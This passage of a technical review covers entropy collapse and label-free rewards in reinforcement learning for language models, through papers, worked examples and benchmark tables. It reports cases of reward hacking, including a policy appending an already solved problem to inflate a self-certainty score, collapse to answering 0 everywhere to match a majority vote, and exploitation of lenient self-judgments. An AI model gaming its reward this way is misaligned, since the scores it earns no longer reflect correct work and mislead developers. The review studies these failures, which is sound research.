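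Here η is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage of token a, and the covariance is taken over tokens sampled from the policy. When the update raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Take the prime number prompt again and treat each answer as a single token. With η = 1, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, one update does this:

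| Token | Before | Advantage | Change in logit (π × A) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 60% | +0.2 | +0.12 | 64.1% |
| 29 | 20% | +0.2 | +0.04 | 19.7% |
| 27 (wrong) | 20% | −0.8 | −0.16 | 16.2% |

The covariance is 0.047, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.047. The exact fall is 0.051, from 0.950 to 0.900. Most of the fall comes from the wrong answer becoming less likely, which is what the developer wants. But the correct answer 29 also becomes slightly less likely, because 23 gets a push three times as large.

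If the prompt instead asks for the largest prime below 30, only 29 is right. The advantages become −0.2, +0.8 and −0.2, the covariance becomes −0.047, and entropy rises to 0.993. So rewarding correctness can raise entropy when the model rarely gives the correct answer. In practice, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, because the model's most likely answers to easy prompts are usually right.

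The sign of the advantage also affects entropy. Sampling favors likely tokens, so a positive advantage usually makes an already likely token likelier, while a negative one moves some of its probability to tokens that the policy didn't sample. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. With ordinary GRPO, it ended at 0.018.

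### The entropy-reward law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code with no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and then drifted toward zero while accuracy leveled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. A simple curve fit the relationship:

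R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. Since entropy can't go below zero, accuracy can't exceed b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.6, for example, accuracy would be 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1, and 40%, the ceiling, at zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with a typical error of 0.5 points on mathematics and 1.9 points on code.

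Cui and colleagues interpret this as the policy trading entropy for reward. The fit alone doesn't establish that, because accuracy and entropy both change steadily during training, and almost any two such quantities will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin and colleagues did this with a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus.

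The law therefore describes runs in which entropy isn't controlled, and its ceiling isn't a general limit. Cui and colleagues likewise restrict the law to training without intervention, and note that work with other models or other kinds of training data has found different patterns. When they controlled entropy with their own methods, they saw no relationship between the level of entropy and accuracy.

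When entropy falls may matter more than its final value. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that the entropy accumulated over a run predicted accuracy better than the entropy at the end. Runs that differed only in their last few steps performed about equally well. This makes sense if entropy helps by producing varied samples to learn from, since the model has little time left to learn from variety at the very end.

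### How well does covariance predict the fall?

Cui and colleagues plotted the covariance and the drop in entropy over one training run, and the two curves had similar shapes. Jin and colleagues repeated the measurement in five training setups and found only weak correlations. They suspect that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, explains the difference. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language model training usually uses AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update using a running record of past gradients. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it by rerunning the experiment with plain gradient descent.

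Yu, Li and Wu (2026) later found a much closer match in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms and compared successive checkpoints. Covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 transitions, with an R² of 0.937, and the median error in the predicted size was 12.7%. The match in size is more impressive, because always guessing a decrease would often get the direction right in runs where entropy mostly falls.

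The two studies tested different parts of the explanation. Jin and colleagues calculated the covariance from advantages, which indicate how the reward should move the logits. Yu and colleagues used the change in the logits that actually took place between checkpoints:

change in H ≈ −Cov( log π(v), Δz(v) )

where Δz(v) is the change in the logit of token v. This is a first-order approximation to the entropy formula, so it should hold for any optimizer as long as the changes are small. It can't explain why the logits moved. The later study also used the full vocabulary and compared checkpoints many updates apart, whereas Jin and colleagues tracked noisy changes from step to step.

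There is good evidence that logit changes of this kind lower entropy, but weaker evidence that advantages predict those changes in a real run. Petrenko and colleagues' more general formula suggests another reason why advantages may not fully predict them: tokens share the model's parameters, so raising one logit also moves others, and the simple formula leaves this out. The three-token example is a fair guide to the direction of the pressure, but not a reliable way to forecast a training run from the rewards alone. Yu and colleagues' result also comes from one model family and one random seed, and they trained only a small set of added weights.

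### Clipping, repeated updates and rounding

Some of the fall in entropy comes from clipping in the training code, which usually takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20% in one round. Training therefore stops encouraging a token that starts at 1% to rise once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. The upper limit mostly holds back rare tokens that turned out well, though the lower limit also protects rare tokens that turned out badly.

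*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* confirmed in 2025 experiments that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. DAPO uses this asymmetry by raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% and leaving the lower limit unchanged, a change known as clip-higher. In Jin and colleagues' runs, clip-higher raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.539.

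Reusing samples also affects entropy. In Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs, entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch of samples and at 0.018 with four. But under clip-higher, where entropy was already rising, more updates made it rise faster.

Rounding can also affect entropy. Petrenko and colleagues show that a common 16-bit number format makes the ratio between new and old probabilities look slightly too large on average. The policy then reaches the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, which is the opposite of what clip-higher does. Calculating the ratio in full precision removes the bias. Two teams using the same reward and settings could see different entropy curves because their software rounds differently.

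### What happens to exploration

Lower entropy can hurt exploration even while average accuracy improves. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 2% of the time by an unusual method. In 64 attempts, it has a 73% chance of at least one success. If training cuts the 2% to 0.1%, average accuracy on that problem hardly changes, but the chance of a success in 64 attempts falls to 6%. The policy also samples the unusual method much less often during training, so GRPO has fewer chances to reinforce it.

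A dispute began in 2025 over whether RLVR finds solutions that the base model could not. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each problem. Yu and colleagues summarize the result as showing that RLVR mainly made the model more efficient at producing solutions it could already reach, and that it could reduce the number of problems solved at large k.

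More recent results only partly support that view. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 71.8%, while pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. None of the five algorithms with a reported pass@64 at that size beat the base model. At 3 billion parameters, four of the six algorithms beat it, but by less than a point. The base models' pass@64 scores were already near the maximum, leaving little room for improvement.

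Jin and colleagues used a harder mix of five mathematics benchmarks, on which pass@64 rose from 68.4% before training to 74.4% with one update per batch and 71.3% with four. On coding and instruction following, which weren't in the training data, pass@64 fell from 55.3% to 53.2% with one update and 52.5% with four.

A higher pass@64 doesn't prove that the solutions are new, because the base model might find them with a thousand samples. Almost no solution has a probability of exactly zero, so pass@k measures only what is reachable in practice. It also counts correct answers that came from faulty reasoning, since only the answer is checked. This matters more at large k, because a policy has more chances to reach a correct answer by luck.

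Cui and colleagues agree that a ceiling exists if entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. This explanation fits the differences between training setups better than a fixed limit would. The evidence doesn't settle whether RLVR can produce solutions that were never practically available to the base model. All of these experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short runs, so they can't show what longer training of a larger model would produce.

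### Why a plain entropy bonus can fail

The obvious remedy for falling entropy is a bonus that adds α times the average token entropy to the objective. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus made little difference, and at 0.01 entropy rose out of control. At 0.005 entropy stayed steady, but the model was no more accurate than the alternatives. They also tried a KL penalty toward the reference model, which stabilized entropy but made accuracy worse.

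Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, explain why the entropy bonus is hard to tune. Earlier work used entropy bonuses to train, for example, simulated robots that choose a handful of joint movements over perhaps a thousand steps. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, most of which make no sense in any given place.

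The bonus also rewards putting probability on senseless tokens, which far outnumber sensible ones. An even choice between two good words has an entropy of 0.69. A policy that puts 90% on one good word and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100,000 senseless tokens has an entropy of 1.48, more than twice as much, but on average one token in ten is senseless. Even if each token has only a 1% chance of being senseless, a response of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

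A meaningless token also makes the next token harder to predict, which raises entropy at later positions and makes further meaningless tokens more likely. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 0.005, entropy had exploded by step 40. The distribution for the first token of an answer was nearly flat across the vocabulary, and the text was largely meaningless. Cui and colleagues had kept entropy steady with the same α, so a value that works in one setup may fail in another.

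### Selective remedies

Cui and colleagues' two methods target the few tokens that cause most of the entropy collapse. In one model, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov drops a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update. KL-Cov keeps high-covariance tokens but adds a KL penalty that keeps their probabilities close to those of the policy that produced the samples. A larger penalty gave higher entropy. A stability term can therefore preserve variety if it acts on the tokens where variety is disappearing.

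On seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 with GRPO to 52.2. Clip-Cov reached 50.3 and clip-higher 47.2. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, where KL-Cov raised the average from 38.6 with GRPO to 40.6.

SIREN, a method from Jiang and colleagues, corrects the entropy bonus itself. It counts entropy only among the most likely tokens at each position, and only at the positions in a response where entropy is highest. These positions often hold words such as "Once" or "Then", where the reasoning can take a new direction. SIREN also penalizes changes from the initial entropy level instead of maximizing entropy.

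SIREN averaged 46.1% accuracy across five benchmarks, against 44.5% for a plain entropy bonus with α = 0.001. The gain was larger under majority voting, which takes the most common answer among several samples. There, SIREN scored 54.6% against 49.2%. Holding entropy to a target seems to be the most important part of SIREN. A version with only the target reached 52.3% under majority voting, while a version with everything except the target fell to 44.3%. SIREN beat the best rival by 6.6 points, or two problems out of 30, on each of the two AIME competitions tested.

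*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the selection gradual. It gives each position a weight that rises with its entropy and with how close the top two candidates are, then adds a penalty only if the weighted entropy falls below a floor. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.6% accuracy under majority voting, against 35.5% with GRPO. Average accuracy rose less, from 30.3% to 32.7%. A bonus that adjusts α during training reached nearly the same average accuracy, 32.4%, but only 38.7% under majority voting.

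These results mostly come from the people who proposed the methods. Jin and colleagues, who also proposed a method, tested many of the others under the same conditions. All table rows after the first two use four updates per batch.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math accuracy | Math pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.4% | 68.4% | not given |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
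| GRPO | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| Clip-higher | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |
| Adaptive bonus, higher target | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 0.197 |
| Random clipping of positive-advantage tokens | 44.9% | 73.1% | 0.058 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 45.5% | 71.0% | 0.017 |
| Lower weight on positive advantages | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 |

The remedies barely changed accuracy here, but most of them improved pass@64 by 2 to 5 points over GRPO with four updates per batch. GRPO with one update per batch did about as well as most of them without any added method. Dropping positive-advantage tokens at random also matched Clip-Cov's accuracy, though not its pass@64, so selecting tokens by covariance may matter less than weakening the reinforcement of those tokens.

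The entropy term in the advantage comes from *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which adds it to encourage exploratory reasoning. In this comparison, it left entropy slightly lower than plain GRPO did, so a method's stated purpose doesn't reliably predict its effect on entropy. Entropy is also a poor guide to accuracy. When Jin and colleagues compared entropy with accuracy and pass@64 across seven benchmarks, the correlations were mostly weak and varied in sign.

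Yu and colleagues explain part of this by measuring the entropy of successful and failed responses separately. Failed responses generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, even on the same questions. A method can therefore keep total entropy high by preserving the model's uncertainty on problems it gets wrong.

Selective methods can also break down. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses ran to the length limit without giving a final answer. Nearly every response then failed, so the algorithm had no differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, also reports that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them. It describes other runs where low entropy was productive, and advises interpreting entropy alongside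 validation results.

### Entropy and calibration

Jin and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of how an entropy term affects confidence. They trained the same model on the same data and reward with four values of the term's coefficient, α: −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative value penalizes variation, and the positive values are bonuses.

They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses rather than measuring ECE, reasoning that a well-calibrated model should give correct responses more probability. The model did so before training. GRPO raised the probability of both kinds of response and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence was a weaker indicator of whether it was right. The entropy penalty made this worse, and the entropy bonuses made it milder, with the larger bonus helping more.

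The team found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they varied which tokens the model trained on. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage narrowed the gap more than GRPO did. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantage left a wider gap than GRPO did, although the model still became more confident overall.

Only α changed in the first experiment, so the difference between its runs comes from the entropy term, not the reward. However, the measure has a weakness, because as all the probabilities approach 1, their logarithms approach zero, and the gap between correct and incorrect responses has to shrink even if the model still ranks them equally well. The experiment shows that penalizing entropy makes the model more confident in its wrong answers, but it can't show how accurate the model would then be when it is 90% confident. *PAEC* doesn't address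 this either, because Yang and colleagues use "calibration" in its full title to mean adjusting the level of entropy.

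## What happens when agreement or certainty is itself the reward?

Rewarding a policy for certainty, or for agreement among its own answers, usually makes it more accurate for a while, even without labels for correct answers. Accuracy improves early on because training makes the policy's most likely answers even more likely, which helps as long as those answers tend to be right. If training continues on a large set of problems, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls. In the worst cases, the policy gives the same answer to every question. The effects of rewarding stability are easier to see here because it is the whole reward, whereas the entropy terms in the previous section were small additions to a reward for correctness.

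### Three rewards and eight answers

RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, penalizes the average entropy H of the next-token distributions p_t in a response of T tokens:

R(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty. It is the average KL divergence from U, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary V, to the policy's next-token distribution:

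R(y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U‖p_t), where KL(U‖p) = −(1/|V|) Σ log( |V| p(v) )

A majority-vote reward depends only on final answers, not on probabilities. A response gets 1 if its answer is the most common one in the group and 0 otherwise. The winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

Suppose the policy answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the vocabulary has four tokens and only the last token of each response counts. The reasoning differs between responses, so the distributions at the last token differ too. Each cell shows the reward, with GRPO's advantage in brackets.

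| Answer | Responses | Distribution at last token | Correctness | Majority vote | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | 3 | 85 / 5 / 5 / 5% | 1 (+1.29) | 0 (−1.00) | −0.59 (−0.02) | 0.90 (−1.28) |
| 398 | 4 | 60 / 39.8 / 0.1 / 0.1% | 0 (−0.77) | 1 (+1.00) | −0.69 (−0.62) | 2.43 (+0.86) |
| 400 | 1 | 97 / 1 / 1 / 1% | 0 (−0.77) | 0 (−1.00) | −0.17 (+2.54) | 2.08 (+0.37) |

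Majority voting rewards 398, the most common answer. Entropy favors 400, which was sampled only once, because its distribution is the most peaked. Self-certainty favors 398 because the policy gave two of the four tokens almost no probability, even though it was split almost evenly between the other two. It averages over the whole vocabulary, so it gives more weight to excluding tokens than to settling on one.

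These numbers are deliberately unfavorable. In a capable model, confident and common answers are right more often than other answers, and the case for all three rewards depends on that.

### Gains without labels

In early results, RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76.2% to 82.3% on the MATH500 benchmark and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME competition. Part of the gain came from learning to put answers in the format required for grading, since training with a reward for correct formatting alone reached 77.4% and 15.6%.

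RENT trained models on the same problems used to test them, without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems with a separate test set. On that set, Mistral-7B scored 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the formatting reward, but the formatting reward did slightly better for three of the six models.

Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% before training, 52.8% after training on random coin-flip rewards and 57.7% after RENT. So a reward with no information in it produced a gain about a third as large as RENT's.

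Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and also tested it on code.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

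On mathematics, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked almost as well as rewarding true answers. The jump in the code-writing score from rewarding self-certainty is more surprising, but it depended on the KL penalty. The score was 15.3% with β at 0.005 and 8.1% with no penalty, which is lower than before training.

Some of these gains probably reflect abilities the model already had. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B initially scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and rewarding self-certainty raised its score to 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence. More likely, the reward favored responses in which it solved problems it already knew how to solve.

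### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits by sharpening, which means making the policy's existing preferences more extreme. They prove it for the majority vote. Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. The previous formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, applied with the current policy as the reference, gives

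p′ = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way. If the majority answer never changes and every update goes at least some fixed fraction of the way, p converges to 1, and the remaining probability eventually shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor at each step.

Take two questions on which the policy splits 60/40. On 17 × 24, the majority answer is 408, which is right. On the minor composer's birth year, the majority answer is 1871, but suppose the composer was born in 1874. With β = 1 and full updates, accuracy changes like this:

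| Full updates | Accuracy on 17 × 24 | Accuracy on the birth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The reward and the policy's growing certainty are the same in both columns. Average accuracy over the two questions stays at 50% throughout. The policy ends up answering 1871 nearly every time, though training has given it no new information about the composer.

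If seven questions in ten resemble the arithmetic one, average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, the share of questions on which the majority was initially right. This process can't raise accuracy any further. Sharpening could give single answers the kind of improvement that DeepSeek-R1-Zero gets from majority voting, even if the reward contains no new knowledge.

Only the final answer becomes fixed in the limit, although the limit is usually described as a "deterministic policy". Responses that reach that answer keep their relative probabilities from the original model, so the policy could still write many different solutions that all end in 1871.

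The theorem also assumes that the majority answer is stable, which requires many samples. With eight samples from a 60/40 split, the minority answer wins the vote outright about 17% of the time. He et al. checked the assumption with 1,024 samples on each of four problems, and the majority answer never changed. On one problem, the most common answer rose from 6.6% of responses to 99.0% in 50 steps, and nothing in the procedure depended on that answer being correct.

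The proof covers only the majority vote. He and colleagues rewrite each certainty reward as a cross-entropy between two distributions and argue that these rewards also sharpen the policy. An experiment with one of them, the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, is consistent with this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

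### Rise, then fall

On a larger dataset of about 17,000 mathematics problems, the same model at first improved as fast when rewarded for matching the majority vote as when rewarded for matching the true answers. Then its accuracy on competition problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for five different rewards. Performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

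The theorem doesn't fully explain this fall. If every majority answer stayed the same, accuracy would level off at that of the original majority vote. But in many runs the rewards eventually disagreed with a correctness checker almost every time, so majority answers that had been right must have become wrong, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes two responses from step 846 in which the model derives the right result but gives 0 as its final answer. In one, it correctly calculates that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water. In the other, it finds the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both responses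 earned the full reward because every other response in their groups also ended in 0.

One likely explanation for this result is that all problems share the same parameters, so raising the probability of 0 on one problem also raises it a little on others. A policy that answers 0 everywhere always matches the majority vote. Once the policy does this, it is unlikely to recover, because the reward provides no gradient in GRPO when all answers in a group agree, leaving only the weak KL penalty to pull the policy back.

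This case also shows the difference between agreement and knowledge more clearly than the composer's does. The policy could still do the science, but anyone who judged its reliability by agreement would have trusted it most when its answers agreed perfectly and none were correct.

Other rewards fail differently, depending on the cheapest way to raise the score.

| Reward | Cheapest way to raise it | Typical failure |
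|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Write less | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability or negative entropy per token | Add predictable tokens | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Make every distribution more peaked | Slower decline |
| Majority vote | Give the same final answer | Slower decline, then one answer for everything |

The first two rows follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token response has a probability of about 90% and a 100-token response about 37%, so the reward favors shorter responses. Averaging per token removes that incentive but creates one for longer responses. For example, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each to a 100-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.06.

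Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B. After a few updates, the model repeated a single character regardless of the prompt. The base model already repeated itself a lot, and repetitive text has very low entropy. RENT used the same kind of reward on the instruction-tuned version of that model and raised its MATH500 score from 54.8% to 59.7%, so the choice of starting model made the difference between a modest gain and total failure.

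A policy can also exploit a self-certainty reward. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the original model, rather than the current policy, computed the score. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in Zhao and colleagues' runs, but it didn't prevent failures in other studies. Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting they tried, including with a mathematics model that stayed stable under the majority vote.

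### Collapse in code reasoning

The certainty rewards do no better on programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* tested four of them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, they averaged between 731 and 1,049 tokens under the certainty rewards and about 5,300 under GRPO with real test cases. The shorter responses contained fewer words that mark reasoning and were more repetitive.

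As in mathematics, early results looked promising. The model trained with the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, higher than the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. The model trained with the self-certainty reward had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

The damage was partly reversible. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of ordinary GRPO brought the model to 15.1%, about what GRPO achieves from scratch. After 105 steps of self-certainty, the same GRPO training brought it to only 12.0%, compared with 14.8% after 105 steps on the entropy reward. A short period of certainty training therefore did little harm here, but it had no lasting benefit.

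The two groups disagree about what happens to confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty training made a model's confidence a better guide to which of its mathematics answers were right. In the code study, by contrast, confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between them shrank. Timing may explain some of this difference. Zhao and colleagues' main runs made one pass through the data, or about 60 updates, while the code comparison used step 105, when the responses had already collapsed. But the learning rates and tasks also differed, so the effect of timing can't be isolated.

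### The starting model and the number of problems

If these rewards amplify what a model already prefers, how long they work should depend largely on the starting model. Results from He and colleagues support this. Under the majority vote, rewards for a base Qwen2.5 model became almost entirely wrong by step 200, while those for a related model already trained on reasoning examples stayed more than 80% accurate. The base model started with higher entropy, so a wide spread of answers did not protect it.

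Llama-3.2-3B originally gained nothing when majority voting was the reward. After Rahman and colleagues trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, the same reward produced substantial gains. Majority voting still failed when the model saw only final solutions, without the worked reasoning.

He and colleagues use this dependence to define a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match those of a correctness checker. They propose that models that collapse later are better candidates for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, the measure tracked the gains from training with true answers, and computing it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training in full.

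The measure has two weaknesses. First, the match could come largely from one broad division among the seven models. In the fastest version of the test, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Second, He et al. describe the measure as needing no correct answers. The training doesn't need them, but checking the accuracy of the rewards does, at least as they define it.

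Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on subsets of different sizes. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results at 32 and 512 each held across three random seeds. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.057, about half that of the model trained on 512. They attribute the stability on small subsets to the model memorizing a few answers without changing how it responds in general.

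This makes small sets attractive for test-time training, where a developer adapts a model to the problems it must solve. On 40 problems from the AMC, a high-school competition, accuracy rose and then held steady. Accuracy on the separate AIME problems also improved.

The small dataset prevented general damage, but it did not stop the model from becoming certain of its mistakes. In a harsher test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its scores on other competitions still improved. On the 32 problems, however, the model became more and more unanimous, and after 100 steps none of its majority answers was correct. This matters for test-time training because developers who use it usually care about the problems the model trains on.

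The size limit also varies between settings. In the code study, training on 279 programming problems delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and self-certainty fell from 16% to 10% on the training problems.

### Can a better reward prevent collapse?

One approach is to reward the path to an answer as well as the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) proposes CoVo, which collects the different final answers in a group of responses and checks, after each reasoning step, which answer is most likely under the policy. Consistency is the share of these checkpoints at which a response's own answer leads. Volatility is the number of the last checkpoint at which another answer leads, divided by the total number of checkpoints. If a response has five checkpoints, numbered 0 to 4, and its own answer leads from checkpoint 2 onward, consistency is 3/5 and volatility is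 1/5. The reward rises with consistency and falls with volatility.

CoVo also adds a curiosity bonus for reasoning steps to which the policy assigns low probability, with a correction that keeps a few very improbable tokens from dominating. Like an entropy bonus, this works against the loss of variety. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH500 when trained with CoVo, compared with 51.8% when trained with GRPO using true answers.

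CoVo should make the all-zero strategy harder to learn, because reasoning that leads to 68.4 grams would make 0 an unlikely ending. But this works only while some response in the group still answers 68.4. Once they all answer 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, and every response looks perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues similarly set aside prompts with only one distinct answer among the samples, because those prompts contain nothing to learn from.

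*Don't Peek at the Answer* takes the approach described earlier and excludes the answer tokens from the update. Each response's reward is still the fraction of its group that gave the same answer, but the update can no longer directly raise the probability of "0". The method also has the model compare pairs of its own solutions and answer again, which adds votes for little extra compute. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

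| Model | Before training | Majority vote, best checkpoint | Masked answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

Training stayed stable, and the scores came close to those with true answers. The method changes both the reward and the update, so the table can't show how much masking contributed to these results. Masking can't correct a wrong consensus. If most responses wrongly give 1871 for the composer's birth year, the update still reinforces the reasoning that leads to that answer.

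The remaining option is to get information from somewhere other than the policy's preferences. He and colleagues tested a mild form of this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it worked. Using these judgments as the reward worked much better than rewarding certainty. Around step 200 the policy began to exploit its own lenient judgments, but reward accuracy later recovered, and the share of solved puzzles kept rising.

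He and colleagues call this an external reward because checking a sum is easier than finding one. But the judgment still comes from the model, and its quality depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. A compiler or a proof checker is external in a stronger sense, since its result doesn't change when the policy becomes more confident. The model can't check the composer's birth year by calculation, so someone has to look it up.

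## How much output diversity is lost, and at which training stage?

Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, lost about two-thirds of its output diversity between pretraining and release. Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning can still narrow a model's answers sharply on the tasks it rewards, and small experiments suggest a KL penalty slows this narrowing. The size of the loss also depends on how diversity is measured.

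### Four measures that can disagree

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses to each prompt and compared them in four ways.

- **Distinct phrases.** They counted the different phrases of one to five tokens and divided by the number expected from random draws, which corrects for length.
- **Embedding distance.** A separate model turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance between pairs, and 0 means that all responses mean the same.
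- **Logical contradiction.** Another model judged whether the responses in each pair imply or contradict each other. A score of 0 means that they imply each other, 1 that they are logically unrelated, and anything above 1 that they mostly contradict each other.
- **Effective number of distinct outputs.** The Vendi score converts the embedding similarities into a count. If 16 responses formed two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the score would be 2. With a 15/1 split it would be 1.26.

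Three made-up pairs show how the measures can disagree:

| Pair of responses | Distinct phrases | Embedding distance | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's 408" and "The product is 408" | High | Low | Low |
| "Born in 1871" and "Born in 1874" | Low | Low | High |
| Two stories with different plots | High | High | Near 1 |

The diversity measures disagreed widely on story writing. After training, one Olmo 3 model's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model's wording had become more varied, but its stories had become more similar. The Vendi score also fell, but it uses the same embeddings, so it doesn't independently confirm the loss.

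### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

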